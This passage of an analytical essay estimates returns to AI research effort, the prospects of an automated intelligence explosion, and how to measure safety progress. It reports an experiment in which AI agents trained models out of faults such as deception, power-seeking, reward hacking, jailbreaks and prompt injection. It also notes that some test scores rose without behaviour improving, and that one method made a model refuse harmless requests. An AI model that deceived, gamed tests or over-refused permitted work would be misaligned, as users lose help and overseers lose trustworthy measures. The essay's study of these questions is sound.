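The simple sum gave a 5.5-fold rise in research, or about 2.5 doublings, but this does not fit well with how the laboratory behaves. If people and AI were interchangeable, a laboratory that wanted the most research for its money would spend its whole budget on AI and get a tenfold rise. One that keeps paying for people as AI gets cheaper is acting as though it needs both. If it divides its money well and the shares stay equal, the gain is 1.7 doublings. The gain would be 2.5 doublings only if the laboratory could not move its money, perhaps because it is slow to dismiss staff.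 The example shows that a forecaster who looks only at spending can miss a large gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Updating the weights every few months would remove most of this uncertainty. As the price of AI falls, its share of spending will grow if it can easily replace people and shrink if people remain a bottleneck, and its weight in the index will change to match. Such an index requires data on spending shares but no guess about substitution.

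The shares also depend on the laboratory's judgement. If a company overrates its agents and spends too much on them, the index will give them too much weight. The weights will also be distorted if the company cannot buy as much as it wants. Anthropic says that it has never had enough computing power to meet customer demand, so its spending on chips may partly reflect what suppliers could deliver.

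### The price of AI work

Even if the forecaster knew the shares exactly, they would need to know how fast AI work is getting cheaper. Developers charge for their models by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word, so the easiest price to find is the price per token, but it is a poor measure of the price of work. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new model uses five times as many to reason through a problem, the cost of solving it only halves.

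*The Price of Progress* (2025) avoids this by measuring the cost of reaching a given score on a test. It covers April 2024 to November 2025 and uses GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, or 2.3 to 3.3 halvings. Another version of the analysis gave declines smaller by almost a factor of two. *The Price of Progress* attributes the difference to developers having aims other than low-cost performance on these tests, such as faster responses.

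Other tests show much larger falls in price. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Cottier and colleagues in which the price of reaching a given milestone fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the milestone. The effect on effort depends on the share of spending that goes to AI labour. At a share of 10 percent, a fivefold fall in price adds 0.2 doublings of effort and a 900-fold fall adds 1.0. At 50 percent, the same falls add 1.2 and 4.9 doublings.

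Prices for whole pieces of work seem to fall more slowly from one model to the next. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25 percent compared with Fable 5. These are the company's own figures, and each compares only two models. Releases can follow one another quickly, so several such cuts in a year could add up to a large fall. The cost of a whole task is probably closer to the price needed for a research index than the cost of answering an exam question is.

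AI companies also do not pay their own list prices. In the first half of 2025, serving customers cost Anthropic about 88 cents for every dollar of revenue. A year later it cost about 15 cents. If customers had paid the same price for a given job throughout, Anthropic's cost of doing it would have fallen sixfold, and an index built on list prices would have shown no change. The company could reasonably reply that it cannot rent chips to customers while they run research agents, so their real cost is the revenue it gives up. An index that values internal AI work at the cost of running the chips will therefore differ a good deal from one that uses market prices.

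It is harder to price work that earlier models could not do at all. An index can track the cost of a given exam score only back to the first model that achieved it. If a new model can run a week-long experiment on its own and its predecessor could not, the price of that work has fallen from infinity, or from whatever a person would have charged. Research laboratories tend to use their newest models, so they presumably care a great deal about such work.

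Computing power for experiments raises the same question about what to count. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power used to train a leading model has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. If small experiments are enough to test an idea, researchers can run more than three times as many each year as the year before. If experiments have to keep pace with the size of the leading models, the number the chips can support falls by 18 to 34 percent a year. An index based on the price of an hour on a chip would then show effort growing rapidly even as researchers could test fewer ideas each year.

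### The company data that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no ready-made price index fits AI research, because computing power is rapidly getting cheaper and wages are not. They ask companies to publish their total research spending and their own price index every year. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

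Outsiders have partial data on the first two. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, and another that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on work other than final training runs. They found no data on the share that goes to AI labour. The best clue is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could have ended anywhere up to 100 percent. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would mean AI labour is still a minor input, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 percent would mean it has become the main use of the company's research compute.

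To work around this gap, Cunningham and colleagues assumed for their rough estimate that staff and experimental compute both triple every year and that AI labour is still a small part of spending. Effort then also triples every year, or grows by 1.6 doublings, however the budget is divided between staff and experiments. Once AI labour is a larger part of spending, the division of the budget does affect the result. If AI labour grew 100-fold in a year and averaged 10 percent of spending, effort would grow by 2.1 doublings. At 30 percent, it would grow by 3.1 doublings, nearly twice the 1.6 in their estimate.

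A forecast for safety would need the same breakdown for safety research alone, which may use a different mix. Anthropic's weekly figures are slight evidence that it does, because safety's share was about 6 percent of all research compute but about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research. If both weeks were typical, AI labour uses twice the share of compute in safety research that it does in Anthropic's research overall, and cheaper AI labour would raise effort more in safety than in research overall, but two weeks of data from one company are too little to rely on.

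Staff numbers would also have to be more detailed. Cunningham and colleagues ask for separate figures for researchers and engineers and for different levels of seniority. In a METR note about the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill say the companies have released a lot of useful data in recent months but could release much more.

A laboratory's accounts alone cannot show whether it divides its money well. The most direct test would be for a company to give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive, and suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour instead of people. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both, which would be cheaper still.

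The survey might not be precise enough to show how researchers and computing power combine. Suppose that doubling both doubles effort, and that they start out equally important. Doubling the researchers alone would then raise effort 1.5-fold if the two inputs add up, 1.41-fold under the equal-share product and 1.33-fold under the harmonic mean. Few managers could tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, effort would rise 5.5-fold, 3.2-fold or 1.8-fold. Even a rough guess would be informative then, but few managers have seen their team grow tenfold while its computing power stayed the same.

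## Returns measured in AI capabilities research

The logarithmic formula needs a value for k, and the estimates closest to AI safety come from capabilities research. Most of them fall between about 0.8 and 2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort. The data behind them are thin, and small errors matter a great deal because forecasts of automated research differ in kind depending on whether the value is above or below 1.

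### The law of motion

Most of this work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how technology improves:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the efficiency of the technology, which for AI could be the inverse of the computing power needed for a given result. E is the flow of research effort per year. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A.

On the right-hand side, θ only sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how growth changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because people repeat one another's work, doubling the workforce makes growth only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same workforce can achieve.

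For efficiency to keep growing at a constant rate, effort has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The two growth rates then have a fixed ratio:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

This ratio is the returns to research effort, or the number of times efficiency doubles when effort doubles once.

Progress can get harder even when r is high. In Bloom and colleagues' semiconductor data, yearly effort doubled 4.2 times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5, even though research productivity fell 18-fold.

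### From the law of motion to the logarithm

Moving A to the left-hand side of the equation gives

A^(β−1) · dA/dt = θ · E^λ

The left-hand side is now the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Adding up both sides over time gives

A^β = A₀^β + β · θ · S

where A₀ is the efficiency at the start and S is the accumulated total of E^λ. Once S is large enough to make the starting term negligible, taking logarithms gives

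ln A ≈ (1/β) · ln S + constant

This has the same form as P = a + k · log₂(R), where progress P is the number of times efficiency has doubled. If λ is 1, S is the stock of effort R, and k is 1/β, which equals r. If λ is not 1, S differs from R, but k still equals r as long as effort grows at a steady exponential rate.

The approximation fails if the analyst starts counting effort too late. The starting term then still matters, and the first doublings of the counted effort seem to bring little progress. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is hard to know how early to start, because the answer depends on β, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

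In the derivation, A is a power of accumulated effort, so progress is logarithmic in effort only when it is measured in doublings of A. Suppose r is 2, so that three successive doublings of effort raise efficiency from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. Each step adds two doublings of efficiency, so returns are constant by that measure. The number of copies of a system that can run on a given set of chips grows by 3, 12 and then 48, so each step adds four times as many as the one before. The cost of each task falls from $1 to 25 cents, then to about 6 cents, then to less than 2, so each step saves only a quarter as much as the one before. The same research therefore has constant, increasing or diminishing returns depending on the unit, and calling returns "logarithmic" is meaningful only if the unit is specified.

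Erdil and colleagues offer a rule for choosing A. If X is some measure of performance, the analyst can use X, log X or exp X, whichever should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it also builds the logarithmic relation into the measure, so a good fit is weak evidence that research itself follows that relation.

Some popular measures of AI capability are close to a logarithmic scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling. If a doubling of efficiency is as good as a doubling of compute, and r is 1, each doubling of research effort adds 4.5 points to the index.

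Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines r from the start in terms of accumulated effort in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It partly relies on Cotton-Barratt's argument about problems of widely varying difficulty. As in his explanation of the experience curve, improvements multiply, so efficiency grows as a power of effort. Forethought acknowledges that most of the evidence for this relation is speculative or indirect. Another relation might fit better.

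### What happens when AI does all the research

In capabilities research, the output can become an input. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency with which they run doubles the number of AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the law of motion becomes

(1/A) · dA/dt = constant · A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

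Forethought illustrates this with a model in which research consists of writing papers. It starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Efficiency would then become infinite after eight months, although physical limits would stop it first. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

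Each doubling of effort still adds r doublings of efficiency in both cases, so logarithmic returns rule out explosive progress only when effort cannot grow fast enough. AI capabilities research itself produces more effort.

Full automation could also cause a large one-off acceleration when r is below 1, because the workforce would jump in size. Chan and colleagues estimate that it could reach 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction, compared with the thousands that leading companies currently employ. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI systems in one benchmark used on tasks lasting up to eight hours.

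This estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems. Forethought notes that the first systems to match experts at everything might need to "think" for thousands of seconds to equal one second of human thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, but this workforce would soon grow far larger as running costs fell.

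Forethought roughly estimates that the extra researchers might cut the time in which AI software doubles in efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took 30 days and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would improve about 30-fold in 300 days, even though progress would slow throughout. At one doubling every six months, the same improvement would take two and a half years. Whether r is above 1 therefore matters less for the first year of full automation than for the years after it.

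### The estimates

The best data come from computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change before adopting it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises an analysis of these records by Erdil and his colleagues. They measured effort by the number of tests, and progress by how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain in playing strength as each update. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still compatible with the data.

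For four other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They started with a broad range of plausible values for r and updated it with this single data point. They measured effort by the number of people who had published relevant papers. Their median estimates were all above 1, but none was statistically significant. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because its data are much better.

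Chan and colleagues cite newer work by Ho and Whitfill, who used the same kind of author counts in three subfields of AI and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes 1, and it does so narrowly.

Forethought also gives a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Together, these rates suggest an r of about 4. Forethought distrusts this figure because most programmers do not invent algorithms and nearly half of the families hardly improved.

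Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing two growth rates for leading AI models. They assume that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year and that research effort, including experiments, triples, which gives an r of 1.

The table sets these estimates side by side, with Epoch AI's figure for the American economy as a comparison.

| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r |
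|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Productivity | Research effort | 0.25–0.32 |
| Computer chess | Computing time for a given strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Leading AI models | Training compute for a given capability | Staff and experiments | 1 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | Efficiency of the software | Authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training compute for a given accuracy | Authors | 1.4 |
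| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Training data for a given score | Authors | 1.6 |
| Three subfields of AI | Training efficiency | Authors | 1.2–1.9 |
| Boolean satisfiability (testing whether a logical formula can be true) | Efficiency of the software | Authors | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Speed on large problems | Programming jobs and degrees | 4 |

Forethought starts from the computer vision estimate and adjusts it upwards. Combining better training methods with other improvements, such as better prompting and running models faster, could double r, and new capabilities that efficiency measures miss could double it again. Its best guess is 1 to 4 when hardware is growing. Forethought lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, the relevant case for a feedback loop in software alone. Both the upward and downward adjustments are judgements, and each is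 larger than the gap between the computer vision estimate and 1.

### How much the estimates depend on the data

Author counts have the same weaknesses as paper counts as a measure of effort, and the boundary of the field matters even more. For a chess program, the count could include only the people working on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. The narrow count often grows much faster in a new field, Erdil and colleagues note, as it did for safety papers. When efficiency doubles every nine months, r is 1.3 if the number of researchers doubles every year and 2.7 if it doubles every two years.

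The measure of progress is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They also cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 times for all the methods used to build a model. For the first stage of training alone, another study found 2.5 times at the scale of leading models and 1.5 times at small scale. If effort triples each year, the last four estimates imply r values of 1.1, 2.1, 0.8 and 0.4, respectively.

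More basically, the data often cannot show that effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues propose, as a minimum test, that a measure of effort should predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). They often found no measure that passed. Effort and efficiency both rise fairly smoothly in most fields, so almost any growing series fits about equally well. An estimate of r from such data is mostly the ratio of two growth rates, and it is weak evidence that doubling the effort would have changed anything.

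Strictly, the threshold of 1 also applies only if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, since that determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips. Most of the AI estimates concern training efficiency instead. A developer can use more efficient training to build a more capable system, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two are proportional but call the assumption questionable. It could be too pessimistic, since one brilliant researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

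### Why r alone does not give the speed

How fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Averaged across Ho and Whitfill's three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With a difference of 0.39, each doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months.

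A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if colleagues helped one another far more than they got in one another's way. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of other studies that points instead to fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers at any one time. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

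The high λ of 1.40 also gives absurd results for a sudden jump in effort, since a thousandfold increase in the workforce would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Forethought's rough estimate is only three to six times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2 for a thousandfold jump. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year and that the models may fail for extremely large amounts of labour. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, no matter how many researchers work on them.

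One way to model diminishing returns to adding researchers is to make the growth rate depend on the logarithm of their number, replacing E^λ with ln E. Going from 1,000 researchers to a million then only doubles the growth rate, and going from one million to two million raises it by 5 percent. In effect, λ becomes 1/ln E, which is about 0.14 with 1,000 researchers and 0.07 with a million. After full automation, growth in efficiency would slow down unless β were even smaller than this λ. If β were zero, so that ideas never became harder to find, growth would accelerate, but efficiency would not become infinite in a finite time.

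This logarithm applies to researchers working at the same time, whereas the one in the basic formula applies to R, the total effort over the years. A field could have either kind of diminishing returns without the other.

### The computing-power bottleneck

All the AI estimates come from a period when computing power was growing very quickly, and part of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Suppose each doubling of labour or computing power raises research effort by half a doubling. Over some period, the number of researchers doubles once and computing power doubles four times, so effort doubles 2.5 times. If efficiency also doubles 2.5 times, r is 1. An analyst who counts only researchers will estimate r at 2.5. But if the stock of chips then stops growing, doubling the number of researchers will produce only half a doubling of efficiency, so the analyst's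 estimate will be five times too high.

The size of the real bias depends on how much researchers need to experiment. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results, described earlier, depend on whether useful experiments must grow with the leading models. Chan and colleagues write that if they must, the limited data suggest a software-only intelligence explosion is impossible. Better algorithms alone would not remove this constraint. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also let developers train more powerful models with the same chips. If experiments have to match those models, the chips can run no more experiments than before.

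Forethought is more optimistic. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can be informative. With abundant AI labour, companies could also design experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run begins and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools, need little compute to test. But because chips are expensive, companies already have strong reasons to do all of this, so it is uncertain how much more they could gain.

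Some algorithms also need a lot of computing power to be useful at all. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute and relatively small ones at low levels. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 100 changes nothing, because the model is too small to benefit from the better algorithm. In such a world, a burst of automated research would soon stop improving AI systems until someone built more data centres.

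Historical progress might look like this even if the limit is not fundamental. Developers knew they would soon have more chips, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work best on small systems. If computing power stopped growing, they or their AI systems might look for such algorithms and find some. Cunningham and colleagues mention academic laboratories, which have to work with small training runs, as a partial example. Nobody has yet tried this at the scale of a leading company, so the historical record is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

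Researchers cannot use a better model until it finishes training, which could also slow the feedback. Chan and colleagues report that the longest runs take three months or more. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to three weeks and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model. Training time would then delay an acceleration more than prevent it.

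### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

AI systems still do only part of the research, so the condition r > 1 does not yet apply directly. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with a condition for partial automation. They ask when AI capabilities would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of people or chips, and conclude that this happens if

r × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

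If r is 1 and the last term is 6.5, a value taken from the relation between training compute and the ECI, the middle term must be above 0.15. One more ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so by this test the company would be at the threshold if the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

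To estimate how close companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies in early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, while Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. On these figures, the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration.

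The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and it covers only people's work. If the true increase in effort was twofold, the gain was about 4 percent per point.

But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and both the usefulness of AI and its rate of increase have probably risen. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero with the same average, it reached about 17 percent by the end, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not make this calculation, but they expect the gain to be rising. They note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

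The threshold is at least as uncertain. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times, and effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the average gain. If they become only 2.5 times as efficient, the threshold rises to 18 percent. AI labour may now be making effort grow more than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

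Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the middle term without surveying staff about their productivity. If a better model is equivalent to having more AI researchers, the response of effort to capability is AI labour's share of research spending multiplied by a number that converts model quality into an equivalent quantity of researchers. Older studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, AI labour would have to make up just over half of research spending to reach the threshold, while at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall slightly short. The threshold therefore looks harder to reach by this method than by the survey, but the conversion number comes from models that are several years old, and no company has published the spending share.

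In a METR note, two of the paper's nine contributors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also conclude that current gains are below the threshold and probably approaching it, but they cite the same calculation, so their conclusion is not independent support.

A real acceleration could also end quickly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's computing needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up while they worked on it and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and less where it takes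 many, such as designing new kinds of model.

One experiment suggests that research by AI agents reaches diminishing returns sooner than research by humans. METR had AI agents try to make a small language model, NanoGPT, train faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 per 1 percent increase in speed, which METR estimated from interviews with contributors. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one narrow task, and newer models may do better. If the pattern is general, however, values of r from the history of human research are too high for research by AI, because using them assumes that returns diminish at the same rate for both.

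## Whether safety research follows the same curve

All these estimates of r come from capabilities research. Several data series measure effort in safety research, but none measures results, so nobody can fit a returns curve, and any value of k is a guess. Several proxies for progress are possible, but none is ready to use.

### What could stand in for progress

The simplest candidate measure of safety progress is the failure rate on a fixed test, such as the share of disguised harmful requests that a model carries out. To fit a curve, researchers would have to run the same test for years on models of similar capability and record how much work went into each improvement. Developers would have to keep the test out of their training data, and models would have to be unable to detect the test.

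The shape of the curve depends on the scale used to measure progress. If two doublings of effort cut the failure rate from 40 to 20 to 10 percent, the first lowers it by twice as many percentage points as the second, but each halves it. Counting halvings suits a model like Gan's, where progress means a proportional cut in the hazard.

Another possible measure is the effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, such as the hours that skilled testers need to make a model explain how to build a weapon. Progress can be counted in doublings of those hours, but the testers also improve. If they need 10 hours one year and 40 the next, the safeguard seems two doublings stronger. If new tools have also made them twice as fast, those 40 hours equal 80 of the previous year's, and the true gain is three doublings. Plotting a curve would therefore require attackers of constant skill, or a good estimate of how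 their skill has changed. If testers give up after 1,000 hours, the result is only a lower bound. This measure also covers only deliberate misuse, and a model may do harm that nobody asked for.

Researchers could measure progress in safety by the share of known failures they have fixed. This requires a public list of failures with dates, weights for severity, and a rule for when a failure counts as fixed. But research also adds failures to the list, which lowers the score. Researchers who have fixed 40 of 50 known failures score 80 percent. If they then discover 50 more, their score falls to 40 percent, although they know more than before.

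Expert judgement avoids these technical problems. A useful survey would ask the same people the same question every year and define what "half solved" means. It would also need some later event to show whose answers were accurate. The results could be circular, because an expert who knows that the field has doubled in size may report more progress for that reason alone.

### Safety scores that track capability

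Fixed tests are the only one of these candidates with plenty of data, but many have a further problem because their scores rise when models simply become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so they used it as a measure of general capability. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

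Ren and his co-authors treat a correlation below 40 percent as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and two tests that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences correlated with capability about as strongly. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. The amount of computing power behind a model predicted its rank on both tests about equally well.

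The developers with the most computing power may also do the most alignment work, so a correlation across models does not prove that capability causes the higher scores. But Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 64.2 percent for MT-Bench even among base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. So a good part of the score seems to come from capability alone.

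Capability gains can inflate estimates of k, the number of points added by each doubling of safety effort. Suppose a safety score rises from 50 to 70 while safety effort doubles twice, which looks like 10 points per doubling. If the newer model would have scored 65 without any safety research, the research added only 5 points, and k is 2.5. An analyst who ignored capability would overestimate k by a factor of four. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a safety test good, because the test may still measure nothing important.

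One way around the problem is to keep the model fixed and vary only the amount of research into making it safer, as a 2026 experiment roughly did.

### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten faults:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy)
- carrying out harmful requests that a user has disguised (jailbreaks)
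- obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support (hallucination)
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small open model, and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so it was zero if the model failed to improve on any one test.

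The best methods closed 82 percent of the gap for deception and 26 percent for sycophancy. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly reduced bad behaviour in longer conversations with an AI auditor. However, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The experiment's check on capabilities did not flag these drops because it had so few test questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

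Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose training methods. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. The result therefore does not show that five agents working for a day are worth 28 researchers. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

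Two longer runs come closest to a returns curve for safety research. In each, 12 agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a single larger model. The score, out of 100, combines how many of the ten improved and by how much. Because the number of agents stayed the same, hours are a fair measure of accumulated effort. The table gives the best score so far among methods that passed every check.

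| Model | 2 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 11.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

On GLM, each doubling of time after the first two hours added about 1.7 points during the first day, 0.7 over the next two days and 2.7 after that. The average over the week was 1.6 points per doubling, so a logarithm describes the progress tolerably well. On Qwen, each doubling added 4.5 points during the first day, nearly 12 over the next two days and nothing after that, although the agents submitted another 112 methods after finding the best one. That looks more like a burst of progress followed by a ceiling. These data cannot distinguish a logarithm from several other curves, because there was only one run per model and the best score moves in jumps.

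The ceiling also depended on a choice about how much helpfulness to give up. The agents on GLM found a method that scored 48.0, more than twice the winner's score, but it failed the evaluation because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Almost all the rejections in that run were for this reason. A laboratory willing to sell a less helpful model would have measured much better returns from the same research.

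Higher test scores did not always mean better behaviour. For two faults, Chen and his co-authors audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. On prompt injection, where the auditor rated bad behaviour from 1 to 10, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than the middling method. Chen and his co-authors offer three explanations for this flattening without choosing between them. Training to do well on these tests may not be able to improve behaviour any further, the small models may already be about as safe as they can get, or real safety may rise with the logarithm of the test score, in which case the flattening would come only from the way the graph is drawn.

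The kind of method mattered more than the number of attempts. When the rules limited the agents to the simplest form of training, imitating examples, they closed at most 6 percent of the gap for sycophancy. One of these groups proposed more methods than any other and finished last, at 4.5 percent. Allowing one additional technique raised the result to 18.7 percent, and removing the limits raised it to 26.4 percent. These results fit the ceiling that Wu's model predicts for a fixed set of approaches, but the evidence covers only one fault, with one run for each set of rules.

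The measured returns also depended on the choice of test. A group of agents that worked on a single prompt-injection test closed 71 percent of the gap on it. The same trained model got 12 percent worse on a second prompt-injection test and 2 percent better on a third. Measuring progress by the first test alone would have made the returns look excellent, even though the research had achieved almost nothing.

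All of this concerns faults that people already know how to test for. Agents have nothing to work towards if a fault is new, or too rare to show up in a test. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. The same computing power would allow far fewer attempts to fix those faults. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns can be high for well-defined faults, but it provides little evidence about k for the problems that worry safety researchers most.

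### Comparing alignment with steam engines and Apollo

A different approach is to estimate how much of the whole job is done. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post by a writer who goes only by Roger, starts from a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The scale's five levels are trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP (an unsolved problem in mathematics) and impossible. Roger asked chatbots to estimate how many person-years each of the middle three has taken, and how many AI safety has taken so far.

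| Project | What the estimate includes | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, 1700–1900 | Safety work only | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo programme, from 1903 | All the rocketry that led to it | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | Mathematicians' work | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, since 2001 | Safety and alignment work, including part-time | 3,600–27,000 |

He then compared the fields at 10,000 person-years of effort, his middle estimate for AI safety. By that point, steam engineers had reached the 1880s and were nearly finished. Rocket engineers had reached about 1950 and were test-firing captured German missiles, nearly two decades before the first Moon landing. AI safety seemed to him less advanced than steam engine safety was at that point but more advanced than rocketry, so he concluded that the total work alignment requires is probably between the two. His gut feeling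 is that the field is about 10 percent of the way there, or perhaps 20 percent if one leaves out routine work.

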